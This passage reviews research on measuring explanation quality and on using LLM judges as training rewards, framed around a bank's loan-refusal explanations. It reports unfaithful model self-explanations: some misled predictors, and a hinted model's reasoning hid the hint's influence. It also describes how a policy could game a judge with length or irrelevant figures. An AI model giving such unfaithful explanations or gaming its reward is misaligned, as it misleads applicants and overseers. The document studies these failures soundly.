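In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one short stretch of each curve, and a coloured overlay marked the stretch it had supposedly used. For one group, the overlay was in exactly the right place. For the others, it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the true stretch and some irrelevant curve beside it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the AI's decision on 20 new curves.

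With a fully correct overlay, people predicted 69% of decisions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 62.5% with the 85% overlay, a difference too uncertain to interpret, and 54% and 52.5% with the two worst. The share of people who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% with the fully correct overlay. It was still 40% and 37% in the two worst groups, although those groups overall predicted little better than chance.

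With all four groups combined, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.43 when the overlay was fully correct, and mostly close to zero otherwise. These were exploratory results from groups of about 50 people, and the explanations were pictures, so the results may not carry over to written explanations. If they do, they are a problem for the bank, because ratings would give some information about understanding when every explanation is true, but a model in training writes both true and false explanations, and the ratings would be least informative about the false ones.

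### Do ratings predict better decisions?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two styles of explanation in two online experiments. People saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. One style listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals for which the AI had the fat content.

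In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They got 64% right with either style, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. In the second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Of the 102 participants, 65 saw explanations, half of them in each style. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, which they also trusted more (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), even though the lists made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals. When it was right, they did about equally well with both styles.

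The experiments are also evidence against using inferability as a substitute for decision usefulness, because the prediction task showed no difference between the styles. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can accept the advice without doing so.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a follow-up study, tested whether people do better when the design makes them think first. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others made people ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate designs and 27% with the other three.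 People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals.

Trust and preference were negatively correlated with performance on the meals that the AI got wrong. However, average ratings were only slightly higher for the immediate designs than for the slower ones (3.91 and 3.72 for trust, 3.78 and 3.62 for preference), and neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the slower designs significantly more complex.

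The two studies are stronger evidence against ratings of trust and preference than against ratings of clarity. In the 2021 study, most of the designs used the same form of explanation, and people rated the system as a whole. In the second experiment of the 2020 study, people also rated how well they understood each recommendation. These ratings did not differ between the two styles, although people caught the AI's errors 15 percentage points more often with the better style.

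### The case for asking people anyway

Understanding is partly an experience. An explanation has not done everything it should if an applicant can predict the bank's decisions but still feels dismissed. If the aim is for people to feel that they understand, the most direct test is to ask them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) acknowledges this, but cautions that lay people's satisfaction may reflect the quality of an explanation less well than experts' satisfaction does. Low ratings can also have practical consequences, because a design cannot prevent mistakes if nobody uses it. Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2021 that people might resist using the slower designs.

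Ratings are also quick to collect. Each takes a few seconds, while Baer and colleagues needed 40 predictions from each participant, and the typical session took 12 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues concede in the 2020 paper that tests on realistic tasks are expensive and could slow research down, and they recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance.

Ratings can also detect differences that right-or-wrong answers miss. In the first 2020 experiment, people predicted equally well with both styles but trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals (3.55 against 3.40). Detecting a difference helps only if developers care about it, and when people had to make the decisions themselves, they missed more errors with the more trusted style. The most defensible use of ratings is probably to choose between explanations that developers have already checked for accuracy. For the bank, that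 would mean discarding the false explanation before anyone rates it.

### Can a reader see which reasons mattered?

Ratings would be a better guide to faithfulness if readers could tell from the text which stated reasons had affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested language models on a version of this task, using the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering mathematics problems. To measure a step's importance, they cut the text off just before the step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. If the model reached its original answer 52% of the time without the step and 94% of the time with it, the step had raised the probability of that answer by 42 percentage points.

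Those figures come from a real example in which the model was solving a geometry problem and wrote two sentences that look much alike. In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which made no difference to the answer. In the second, which came later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a particular point, and that step raised the probability from 52% to 94%.

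Du and colleagues counted a step as important if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. In the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 1.8% of steps qualified. They then asked four language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of every step, and scored each judge on how well it ranked the important steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and because the measurements of importance are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6. The best of the four judges scored one ninth of that.

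Fine-tuning the judges on the measurements helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The fine-tuned judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those and 0.065 to 0.10 on correct solutions. Part of the gap may arise because the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint at the answer. Without the hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step, meaning one that made much difference to the answer. With the hint, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but only 15% of its responses contained such a step.

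A judge in this study could read the reasoning correctly and still score low. If the model would have reached the same answer from any point in the text, a logically necessary step can have no measured importance, and a judge that called it important would be marked wrong. The study had no human judges, so it does not show how well people would do. But the model judges could tell little about a reason's influence from the way it was written, and the bank's judge also sees only the text.

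Models' explanations of their own decisions are informative on average. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether such explanations helped other models predict what the first model would do, and they usually did. But about 7% of the explanations from frontier models, and about 15% of those from two small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between the deaths of four men and four women. It let the men die, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. If the 7% rate held for loan refusals, a bank that sent out 1,000 explanations would seriously mislead about 70 people. Those people might not be able to tell from the wording that their explanations were misleading.

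### Can a weaker reader use the reasoning?

Researchers can give reasoning to a less capable reader and see whether it helps, instead of asking a judge whether it is clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) did this with 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. The problems came from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and the logic section of the American law school admission test. The researchers took reasoning that led to a correct answer, cut it off at various points and had two small models continue from there. A model's reasoning scored higher the more often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over all the cut-off points.

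More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, answering 81% of problems correctly, but came eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was a large exception, as it was among the three most accurate models and came first for usefulness. Longer reasoning tended to help more, but the ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers corrected for length. It also stayed similar when they left out every excerpt that already contained the answer.

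Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with two general reward models and a third that rates individual steps in mathematics. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores had almost no relationship with how useful the reasoning was to the small models, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02 for individual pieces of reasoning. This is the result most relevant to training, and it means that a developer who took a high reward as a sign of usable reasoning would have been mistaken. Nobody had trained or instructed these reward models to assess clarity for a weaker reader, so a judge with a suitable instruction might do better.

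Usefulness to a small model is also only a rough guide to usefulness to a person, and Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers. The small models can follow thousands of words of repetitive reasoning that a loan applicant would stop reading.

### Rebuilding instead of rating

An earlier method doesn't use ratings. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) presents the LINT score, which is meant to measure how easy computer programs are to understand, particularly programs that play a strategy game. GPT-4 describes a program in ordinary language, without going through it line by line, and a second copy of GPT-4 checks the description for programming jargon. A third copy sees only the description and a guide to the programming language, and tries five times to rebuild the program. The score is how closely the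 best rebuilt program behaves like the original when both are run.

To validate the score, the researchers chose ten simple tasks in the language C, such as computing factorials or playing noughts and crosses. They compared ordinary programs for these tasks with winning entries for the same tasks from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the ordinary programs, for a score of 1.0, and none of the contest entries, for a score of 0.0.

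For a finer test, the researchers padded the game-playing programs with lines that did not change their behaviour. For 20 programs written by a computer, the copy chose the same action as the original 94.5% of the time before the padding, 86.6% after 10 extra lines and 73.2% after 23. Agreement also fell for ten programs written by people, from 98% to 92% and then 85%.

These results show that the score falls when someone makes code harder to read by known methods. They don't show that the score tracks human understanding, because no person read any of the programs. The researchers assumed that more useless lines make a program harder for people to understand, which is reasonable, but people might skip the padding more easily than GPT-4 does, or get lost in it sooner. The contest entries are also so extreme that almost any measure of readability would separate them from ordinary code. Bashir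 and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who hopes to learn from the programs, so a program it rates highly may still baffle the beginner.

The bank could borrow the idea by having one model read an explanation and predict the decisions on other applications. The score would be the share of correct predictions. The plain explanation would score well, and the false one would score badly unless credit history happened to correlate with debt. But the dense explanation would probably score as well as the plain one, because a language model can interpret the term DSTI.

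Bashir and colleagues advise against making LINT a training target, because a system trained on it could ignore the rules for writing descriptions and produce ones that people cannot interpret. For example, a description that copied out the program would let the second model rebuild it perfectly.

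## What counts as replicating human judgement

Even if people's ratings do measure how good an explanation is, the bank would still have to show that its judge's ratings agree with them. Different measures of agreement can give opposite results. For example, a judge can match people's average rating exactly while giving its highest ratings to the explanations they like least.

### The statistics that studies report

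Two applicants ask why the bank refused them, and the bank's model writes three explanations for each. The first case is complicated, so all three explanations are hard to follow, and people rate them 1, 2 and 3 out of 7. The second case is simple, and people rate its explanations 5, 6 and 7. The language-model judge rates the same explanations, in the same order, 3, 2 and 1 in the first case and 7, 6 and 5 in the second.

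Studies use six main statistics to describe such a judge. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Spearman correlation* does the same after replacing each rating with its rank. *Cohen's kappa* compares the share of identical ratings, p_o, with the share that chance would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The judge and the people give the same rating to two of the six explanations, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 1/3. Both use the same six ratings, once each, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 1/6 and kappa is 0.2.

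*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement between the raters and D_e is the disagreement expected if their ratings were matched at random. It works for any number of raters and can count a four-point gap as a larger disagreement than a one-point gap. The *difference in mean score* is the judge's average score minus the people's. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge and the people favour the same explanation.

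| Statistic | All six explanations | Within each case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | −1 | A constant difference in level |
| Spearman correlation | 0.54 | −1 | The size of the gaps between ratings |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0 | How far apart two different ratings are |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared gaps) | 0.74 | −0.67 | Whether disagreements are random or systematic |
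| Difference in mean score | 0 | 0 | Which explanation got which rating |
| Pair accuracy | 60% | 0% | How much better one explanation is |

The correlation of 0.71 comes entirely from the difference between the two cases. The judge and the people both rate the second applicant's explanations above the first's, but within each case the judge ranks the explanations in the reverse of the people's order. GRPO compares explanations of the same refusal, so the draft that people rated 1 gets an advantage of 1.22 and the draft they rated 3 gets −1.22. Training would therefore make the worst explanation of each refusal more likely.

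A judge could get an even higher overall correlation without reading the explanations. If it looked only at the applicant's case and gave every draft a 2 in the complicated case and a 6 in the simple one, the correlation would be 0.93, but every advantage would be zero. Translation researchers use similar scorers to test methods of measuring agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes these "sentinel" metrics, one of which sees only the source text and so gives all translations of a passage the same score. A good method should rank such a metric low.

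One remedy is to calculate the statistic separately for each case and then take the average. *Ties Matter* (2023) calls this grouping by item and defines it as

(1/M) Σ_j Corr(people's ratings for item j, judge's ratings for item j)

where M is the number of items, here the two refusals. The result for the bank's judge is −1. The choice of grouping often matters more than the choice of coefficient. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) combined four ways of grouping with three coefficients, and no two of the twelve combinations ranked a set of automatic metrics identically. The rankings differed most when the grouping differed. The coefficient can matter too. In *Beyond correlation* (2024), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues report a judge of summaries whose relevance ratings had an alpha of 0.25 with people's and a Spearman correlation of 0.53.

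### Evaluation-grade and reward-grade agreement

Suppose an old model wrote the three explanations that people rated 1 to 3, and a new model wrote the three they rated 5 to 7. The judge's average ratings for the two models are 2 and 6, the same as the people's, so it correctly identifies the new model as better. Its agreement is *evaluation-grade*, meaning it is good enough to compare averages over many outputs. A reward needs *reward-grade* agreement, which means putting similar explanations of one case in the right order.

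*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a finding by Brocai and Becker that disagreements about texts are concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality, which limits their effect on rankings in an evaluation. These disagreements matter more in training, which depends on comparing a policy's explanations of the same refusal, because those explanations are often nearly equal in quality.

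Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 across all prompts, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest score captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would give over random ones. Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two similar responses the same score about two-thirds of the time. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar responses apart.

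A pilot with 24 prompts was closer to training conditions, because one model wrote all the responses to each prompt. GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, yet the judge's choices captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but it shows that the two kinds of agreement can differ widely.

Landesberg did not train any models, and picking one response out of four is in some ways a harsher test than training, because random errors largely cancel out in training. A weak positive correlation within prompts can therefore still improve a policy. A correlation of zero would provide no useful signal, and a negative one would make the policy worse.

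The two uses also tolerate different errors. A judge that rates every explanation a point too high makes the bank think its explanations are better than they are, but doesn't harm training. Conversely, when Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the reference scores without changing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the judges' choices hardly improved.

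A judge's preference for length harms training. Suppose people give three explanations of one refusal a 5, a 6 and a 7, and the explanations are 200, 125 and 50 words long. A judge that agrees with people but adds a point for every 50 words beyond the first 50 gives them 8, 7.5 and 7. The longest explanation, which people rated lowest, then gets the highest advantage. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called the tendency to favour longer answers, even when they are less clear or accurate, verbosity bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it varies between families of models, so a correction that works for one provider's judge may not work for another's.

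### People as the yardstick

Whether a correlation of 0.5 with people is good depends on how well people agree with one another. There is no correct rating of clarity to check against, so the bank can compare its judge only with human raters, who may differ widely. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first asked crowd workers to rate explanations, and agreement among them (alpha) was 0.139. Among trained research assistants it was 0.721. No judge could have agreed closely with the individual crowd workers, because they hardly agreed with each other.

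Disagreement among people can also make a judge look better than it is. If two people give different ratings, a third rating chosen at random will match one of them or neither, so it can't lower their agreement. Elangovan and colleagues show the effect with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Across all questions, people had an alpha of 0.70 with each other, and Claude 3 Sonnet had an alpha of 0.72 with the majority answer. On the 58% of questions where all five people agreed, Sonnet's alpha was 0.83. On the most disputed 16%, it was 0.37, compared with 0.04 among people. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that Sonnet seemed to match people because of the disputed questions. The comparison on unanimous questions is a little unfair to Sonnet, since selecting them guarantees the five people a perfect score, which a sixth person would probably not have reached either.

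They also point out that researchers designed statistics such as alpha for human raters, whose errors tend to be random, but a language model tends to repeat its errors. The bank's judge could therefore have the same alpha as a careless applicant and be far more dangerous to use as a reward.

A judge can match the average human rating without matching any person's rating. Suppose half the readers of the bank's dense explanation are loan officers, who give it a 7, and half are applicants, who give it a 1. A judge that gives it a 4 matches the average exactly, but no reader gave it a 4. If the bank trains on that average, its model may learn a style halfway between the two audiences. A reward is a single number, so the developers must decide whose opinion it should represent.

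Several methods can show how much raters' opinions vary. Elangovan and colleagues group texts by their median human rating and compare how often people and the judge gave each score within a group. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable instead of forcing them to pick one. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, choosing a judge by the usual check against a single correct label gave them one that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method.

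### Could the judge replace a rater?

None of these statistics comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide one by asking whether a judge represents a group of people as well as one of its members does. Their test needs at least three people, and between 50 and 100 texts are usually enough. For the bank, it would work like this:

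1. Leave out one person.
2. For each explanation, measure how far the judge's rating is from the remaining people's ratings, and do the same for the person left out. For numerical ratings, the distance is the root mean square difference.
3. Count the share of explanations on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
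4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

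Suppose three people rate an explanation 5, 6 and 7, and the judge rates it 6. If we leave out the person who gave the 7, the judge's distance from the other two ratings is 0.71, while that person's is 1.58. The judge is closer, so this explanation counts in its favour.

The allowance, ε, strongly affects the result. In experiments on ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that almost every judge passed with an ε above 0.3 and almost none with an ε below 0.05. They also proved that the ideal judge under their test always gives the mean rating, or the majority answer when the ratings are categories. The basic test therefore favours a judge whose ratings don't show disagreement among people.

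A judge can also pass without being useful as a reward. In one of the datasets, people rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, and gave the top mark of 5 in 89% of cases. The small model Mistral-7B passed because it gave a similar share of 5s, while stronger models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and did much worse. A judge that gave only 5s would match most of the human ratings but would give GRPO nothing to learn from. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare ratings more weight and another that compares ranks. To test whether a judge agrees with people well enough to serve as a reward, the bank would have to rank the explanations of each refusal separately.

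*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people rate every text. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.70, the mixed group needs at least about 0.67, with enough data to rule out chance. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt.

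Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people's alpha is below 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell to about 0.1. Huang and colleagues' crowd workers would have been below 0.2. Researchers can also run the test on separate groups of people. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

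### What each premise requires

Measuring the judge cannot support the premise that people's ratings show how good an explanation is. That premise needs tests of what people can predict or decide using the explanation. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that people and the judge share.

The bank needs reward-grade agreement to support the premise that the judge's ratings agree with people's. Its developers should collect several explanations of each refusal from their own model, have applicants rate them, and compare the judge's ranking within each set with the applicants'. A replacement test is also useful because it takes into account how much applicants disagree with each other, but it cannot substitute for that comparison.

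The most demanding premise is that agreement survives training, because the judge must then agree with people on explanations unlike those the bank has checked. Agreement on one set of texts is weak evidence that it will. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the ranking of judges by Cohen's kappa changed across three benchmarks. It also measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Three of the judges did so at least 2.4 times as often on a harder benchmark, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent.

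If the judge agrees with applicants for the same reasons, the bank has better grounds to expect it to rate new explanations as applicants would. Applicants may like the plain explanation because it names the actual limit, while the judge scores it highly because it contains two percentages. Their ratings would then match only until the policy started adding irrelevant percentages. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, looked for such differences by asking dietitians, psychologists and a model to choose between answers, explain their choices, and compare the answers on accuracy, clarity and other qualities. But a judge's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The bank could learn more by changing one feature of an explanation at a time, such as removing the limit or adding a meaningless percentage, and checking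 whether the judge's and applicants' ratings change in the same way.

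## How closely model ratings of explanations match human ratings

Researchers have compared models with people as raters of explanations in about a dozen settings, from hate speech to the inner workings of neural networks. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to none. It tends to be high when the rater can check an explanation against known facts, and lower when the rater has to say how satisfying the explanation is. None of these settings involved loan refusals, so the bank would still have to run its own test, but the results suggest what it might find.

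### An early test with GPT-3.5

The 2024 study by Huang and colleagues is partly of historical interest because its judge was GPT-3.5, but it measured agreement in more ways than most later work. The researchers took 100 explanations from each of three datasets. The first dataset explained how two sentences were logically related, the second why a public claim was true or false, and the third why a social media post was implicitly hateful. Three of seven trained graduate students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. GPT-3.5 rated each explanation three times, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

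Across the three datasets and two qualities, Pearson correlations between the model's ratings and the students' ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, and Spearman correlations from 0.50 to 0.85. Correlations were weaker for clarity, which is closer to what the bank wants, than for informativeness. The researchers then tested how well GPT-3.5 sorted explanations into the right category on scales with two, three or seven levels. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, on which 1 is perfect.

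| Levels on the scale | F1 score | Gain over always choosing the commonest level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 to 1.00 | −0.01 to 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.08 to 0.35 |

Scores on the two-level scale were high partly because most of the explanations were good. On the hate-speech explanations, GPT-3.5 scored 0.97 for informativeness and 0.95 for clarity, but a program that rated every explanation good would have scored 0.96 on both. On the seven-level scale, GPT-3.5 often did not match the students' rating exactly, though it was usually within about a point.

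The students and GPT-3.5 also compared pairs of explanations, and the researchers used the earlier ratings to determine the correct order. The students did better on informativeness, by 4.6 percentage points of F1 on average, and GPT-3.5 did better on clarity, by 3.1 points. Both had difficulty with pairs whose ratings were close, and for informativeness in two of the datasets, GPT-3.5 scored below 0.40 even when the ratings differed by three points.

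These results depend heavily on who the raters were. The researchers first tried crowd workers, who barely agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.139, against 0.721 for the students), even though each had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. Before the students began rating, they studied examples of low, moderate and high quality and passed a test that required nine correct answers out of ten. GPT-3.5's instructions also contained examples of high and low scores. The study therefore shows that a model and a group of people can apply a similar standard after being taught it, but refused applicants will have had no such training.

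### Explanations that a judge can check

Some of the closest agreement comes from studies that gave the model doing the rating a correct answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language models explain circuits, which are the parts of a neural network that together carry out a task. The researchers knew how these small networks worked. One network reads a string of letters and outputs the running fraction that are x. One part detects each x, and another calculates the fraction.

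The researchers could therefore write down the right explanation of every part. Two graduate students and two language-model judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, saw this reference answer beside a model's explanation and marked the model's explanation as wrong, partly correct or correct. The researchers compared the lower of the two students' marks with the lower of the two judges' marks.

Weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement, was 0.75 between the model judges and the two students on 110 explanations of single parts of a network. It was 0.80 between the students. On 62 descriptions of a network's whole task, which they marked right or wrong, kappa was 0.86 between judges and students and 0.96 between the students. The judges and students also assessed plans for experiments to test a hypothesis about a part. They had no correct plan to compare these with, and kappa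 fell to 0.48 between judges and students and 0.46 between the students.

Using two judges probably improved agreement with the students. In a second, smaller set, the combined judges and combined students had a kappa of 0.80 on whole tasks, while the kappa between any single judge and any single student was 0.73 or 0.74.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also gave its judge a narrow question. The researchers inserted thoughts into a model's reasoning and asked the model to explain its answer. The judge decided whether the explanation disclosed the real influence, made up another one or avoided naming any. On 500 explanations, it chose the same label as the majority of three people 93.6% of the time. The people agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.87.

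People agreed less in *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how a language model divides its work among specialised parts. Two people and a model gave each example one of two labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 between the model and the people and 0.49 between the two people. Both figures have margins of error of about 0.15, so the difference isn't enough to show that the model was the more consistent rater.

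Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, studied explanations of an agent's moves in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 rated 198 explanations for soundness and fidelity on a scale from 0 to 2, with each final rating decided by majority vote. Soundness meant that the explanation was logically correct, and fidelity meant that it named the inputs that had most influenced the move. The models received a description of what each engine does and figures for each input's influence.

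The abstract reports a weighted kappa of 0.77 with human experts and a Spearman correlation of 0.88. The results table gives lower figures, with a kappa of 0.63 and a Spearman correlation of 0.82 for soundness, and 0.61 and 0.77 for fidelity. The correlations compare the average marks of the models that wrote the explanations, so they measure agreement on how those models rank rather than on individual explanations.

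The experts gave 148 of the 198 explanations full marks for soundness. A judge that gave everything full marks would have matched them 74.7% of the time, and the actual judges matched them 76.3% of the time. Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement, but it doesn't show where the judges went wrong. The judges recognised 25 of the 38 unsound explanations, but only one of the 12 that the experts rated in the middle.

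Belouadah and colleagues found two causes of the judges' mistakes around the middle mark. The judges sometimes took wording too literally, treating "assists rightward movement" as a contradiction of "increases rightward movement". They also gave full marks to fluent explanations that got a few things right but were vague about the rest. When the researchers corrected the wording in the first group of explanations and removed the accurate statements from the second, the judges gave 85% of them the middle mark. This matters for the bank because a policy could learn to combine one correct figure with fluent generalities.

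Agreement can depend on the question, even within a single study. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several model judges assessed 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed well on whether an explanation gave the cause and said what to do about it, but less well on whether it was brief enough, and the people were never unanimous about brevity.

### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

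The bank's question of how well an explanation makes a decision understandable is more like a question about brevity than one about a circuit's function. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions about software that classified irises as one of two species. They showed 38 people, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model either a table of how much each measurement of the flower had counted, some similar flowers, or no explanation. Each person and model rated five statements from 1 to 5, covering understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust.

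People and models all gave their lowest ratings when there was no explanation. Otherwise, agreement between them was inconsistent. GPT-4o's average ratings of the table did not differ significantly from people's on any statement, but its ratings of the similar flowers differed on every statement except understanding. Mistral's ratings differed from people's on four statements about the table and on none about the similar flowers.

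People also rated the two kinds of explanation about equally, whereas GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly on all five statements. If the bank used ratings like these as a reward, it would train its model towards a style that readers like no better than the alternative. But the statistical tests make the difference in GPT-4o's ratings look larger than it was, because its 38 sets of answers came from one model and hardly varied, so even a small difference would be significant. The paper also compares only average ratings, not the ratings of individual explanations.

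*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* has by far the most human raters of these studies, with 216 participants. A language model explained film recommendations using prompts that contained different information. Participants rated 20 explanations from each of five prompts on six statements, and about 17 people rated each explanation. Fourteen judges also rated the explanations.

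| What the prompt contained | People's average (rank) | Models' average (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 (1) | 3.55 (2) |
| Lay reader, viewing history, aim of transparency | 3.57 (2) | 3.54 (3) |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.50 (3) | 3.47 (4) |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 (4) | 3.58 (1) |
| The system's actual route to the film | 3.12 (5) | 2.61 (5) |

The prompt whose explanations the models rated highest came fourth with people. Both put the same prompt last, the only one of the five that told the writer how the system had actually chosen the film. The prompt people rated highest contained nothing about the viewer or the system's reasoning, so anything its explanations said about either was invented. It is worrying that both people and models preferred these explanations to ones informed by the system's actual reasoning.

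Grok 4.1 Fast was the judge whose ratings were closest to people's, with an alpha of 0.45 and a Kendall's tau of 0.41. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation based on how many pairs two raters put in the same order. People hardly agreed with each other, with alpha between 0.04 and 0.11 across the five prompts. The models' ratings varied much less than people's. From the last prompt's explanations, the researchers selected one group on which the models mostly agreed and another on which they disagreed more. The standard deviation of the models' ratings was 0.55 for the first group and 0.80 for the second, while that of people's ratings was almost the same for both, at 1.26 and 1.28. The bank therefore could not use several judges to predict which explanations its applicants will disagree about.

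*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested the explanations that language models, compressed to save memory, gave for their own answers. None of the three judge models' ratings had a statistically significant correlation with people's ratings of trustworthiness or coherence. The highest correlations were about 0.5. On trustworthiness, the ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with each other, well above their correlations with people's ratings, while Gemma3-27B's ratings had almost no correlation with those of the other two.

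One study of opinions had a much better result. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 experts rated how well a model had justified its management advice. The judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the experts' average. The judge was far stricter (its mean rating was 3.30 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.45), but a constant difference would not affect training with GRPO.

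Several of these correlations rest on very few data points. The significance levels imply about ten for the management study and 12 for the study of compressed models. With 12 points, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the compressed-model study doesn't clearly show whether its judges agreed with people. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which deals with interpretations of qualitative research data, has the same problem. Its coherence scores correlated with people's ratings of accuracy (0.63) and nuance (0.67), but these correlations were calculated from the averages of only five models.

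### A legal test

The weakest agreement comes from a legal study, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), which used ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, one legal expert and two computer methods each picked out the passages that supported a finding that the state had violated someone's rights. A second expert then judged whether each of the 30 sets supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it. Three open-weight models answered the same questions.

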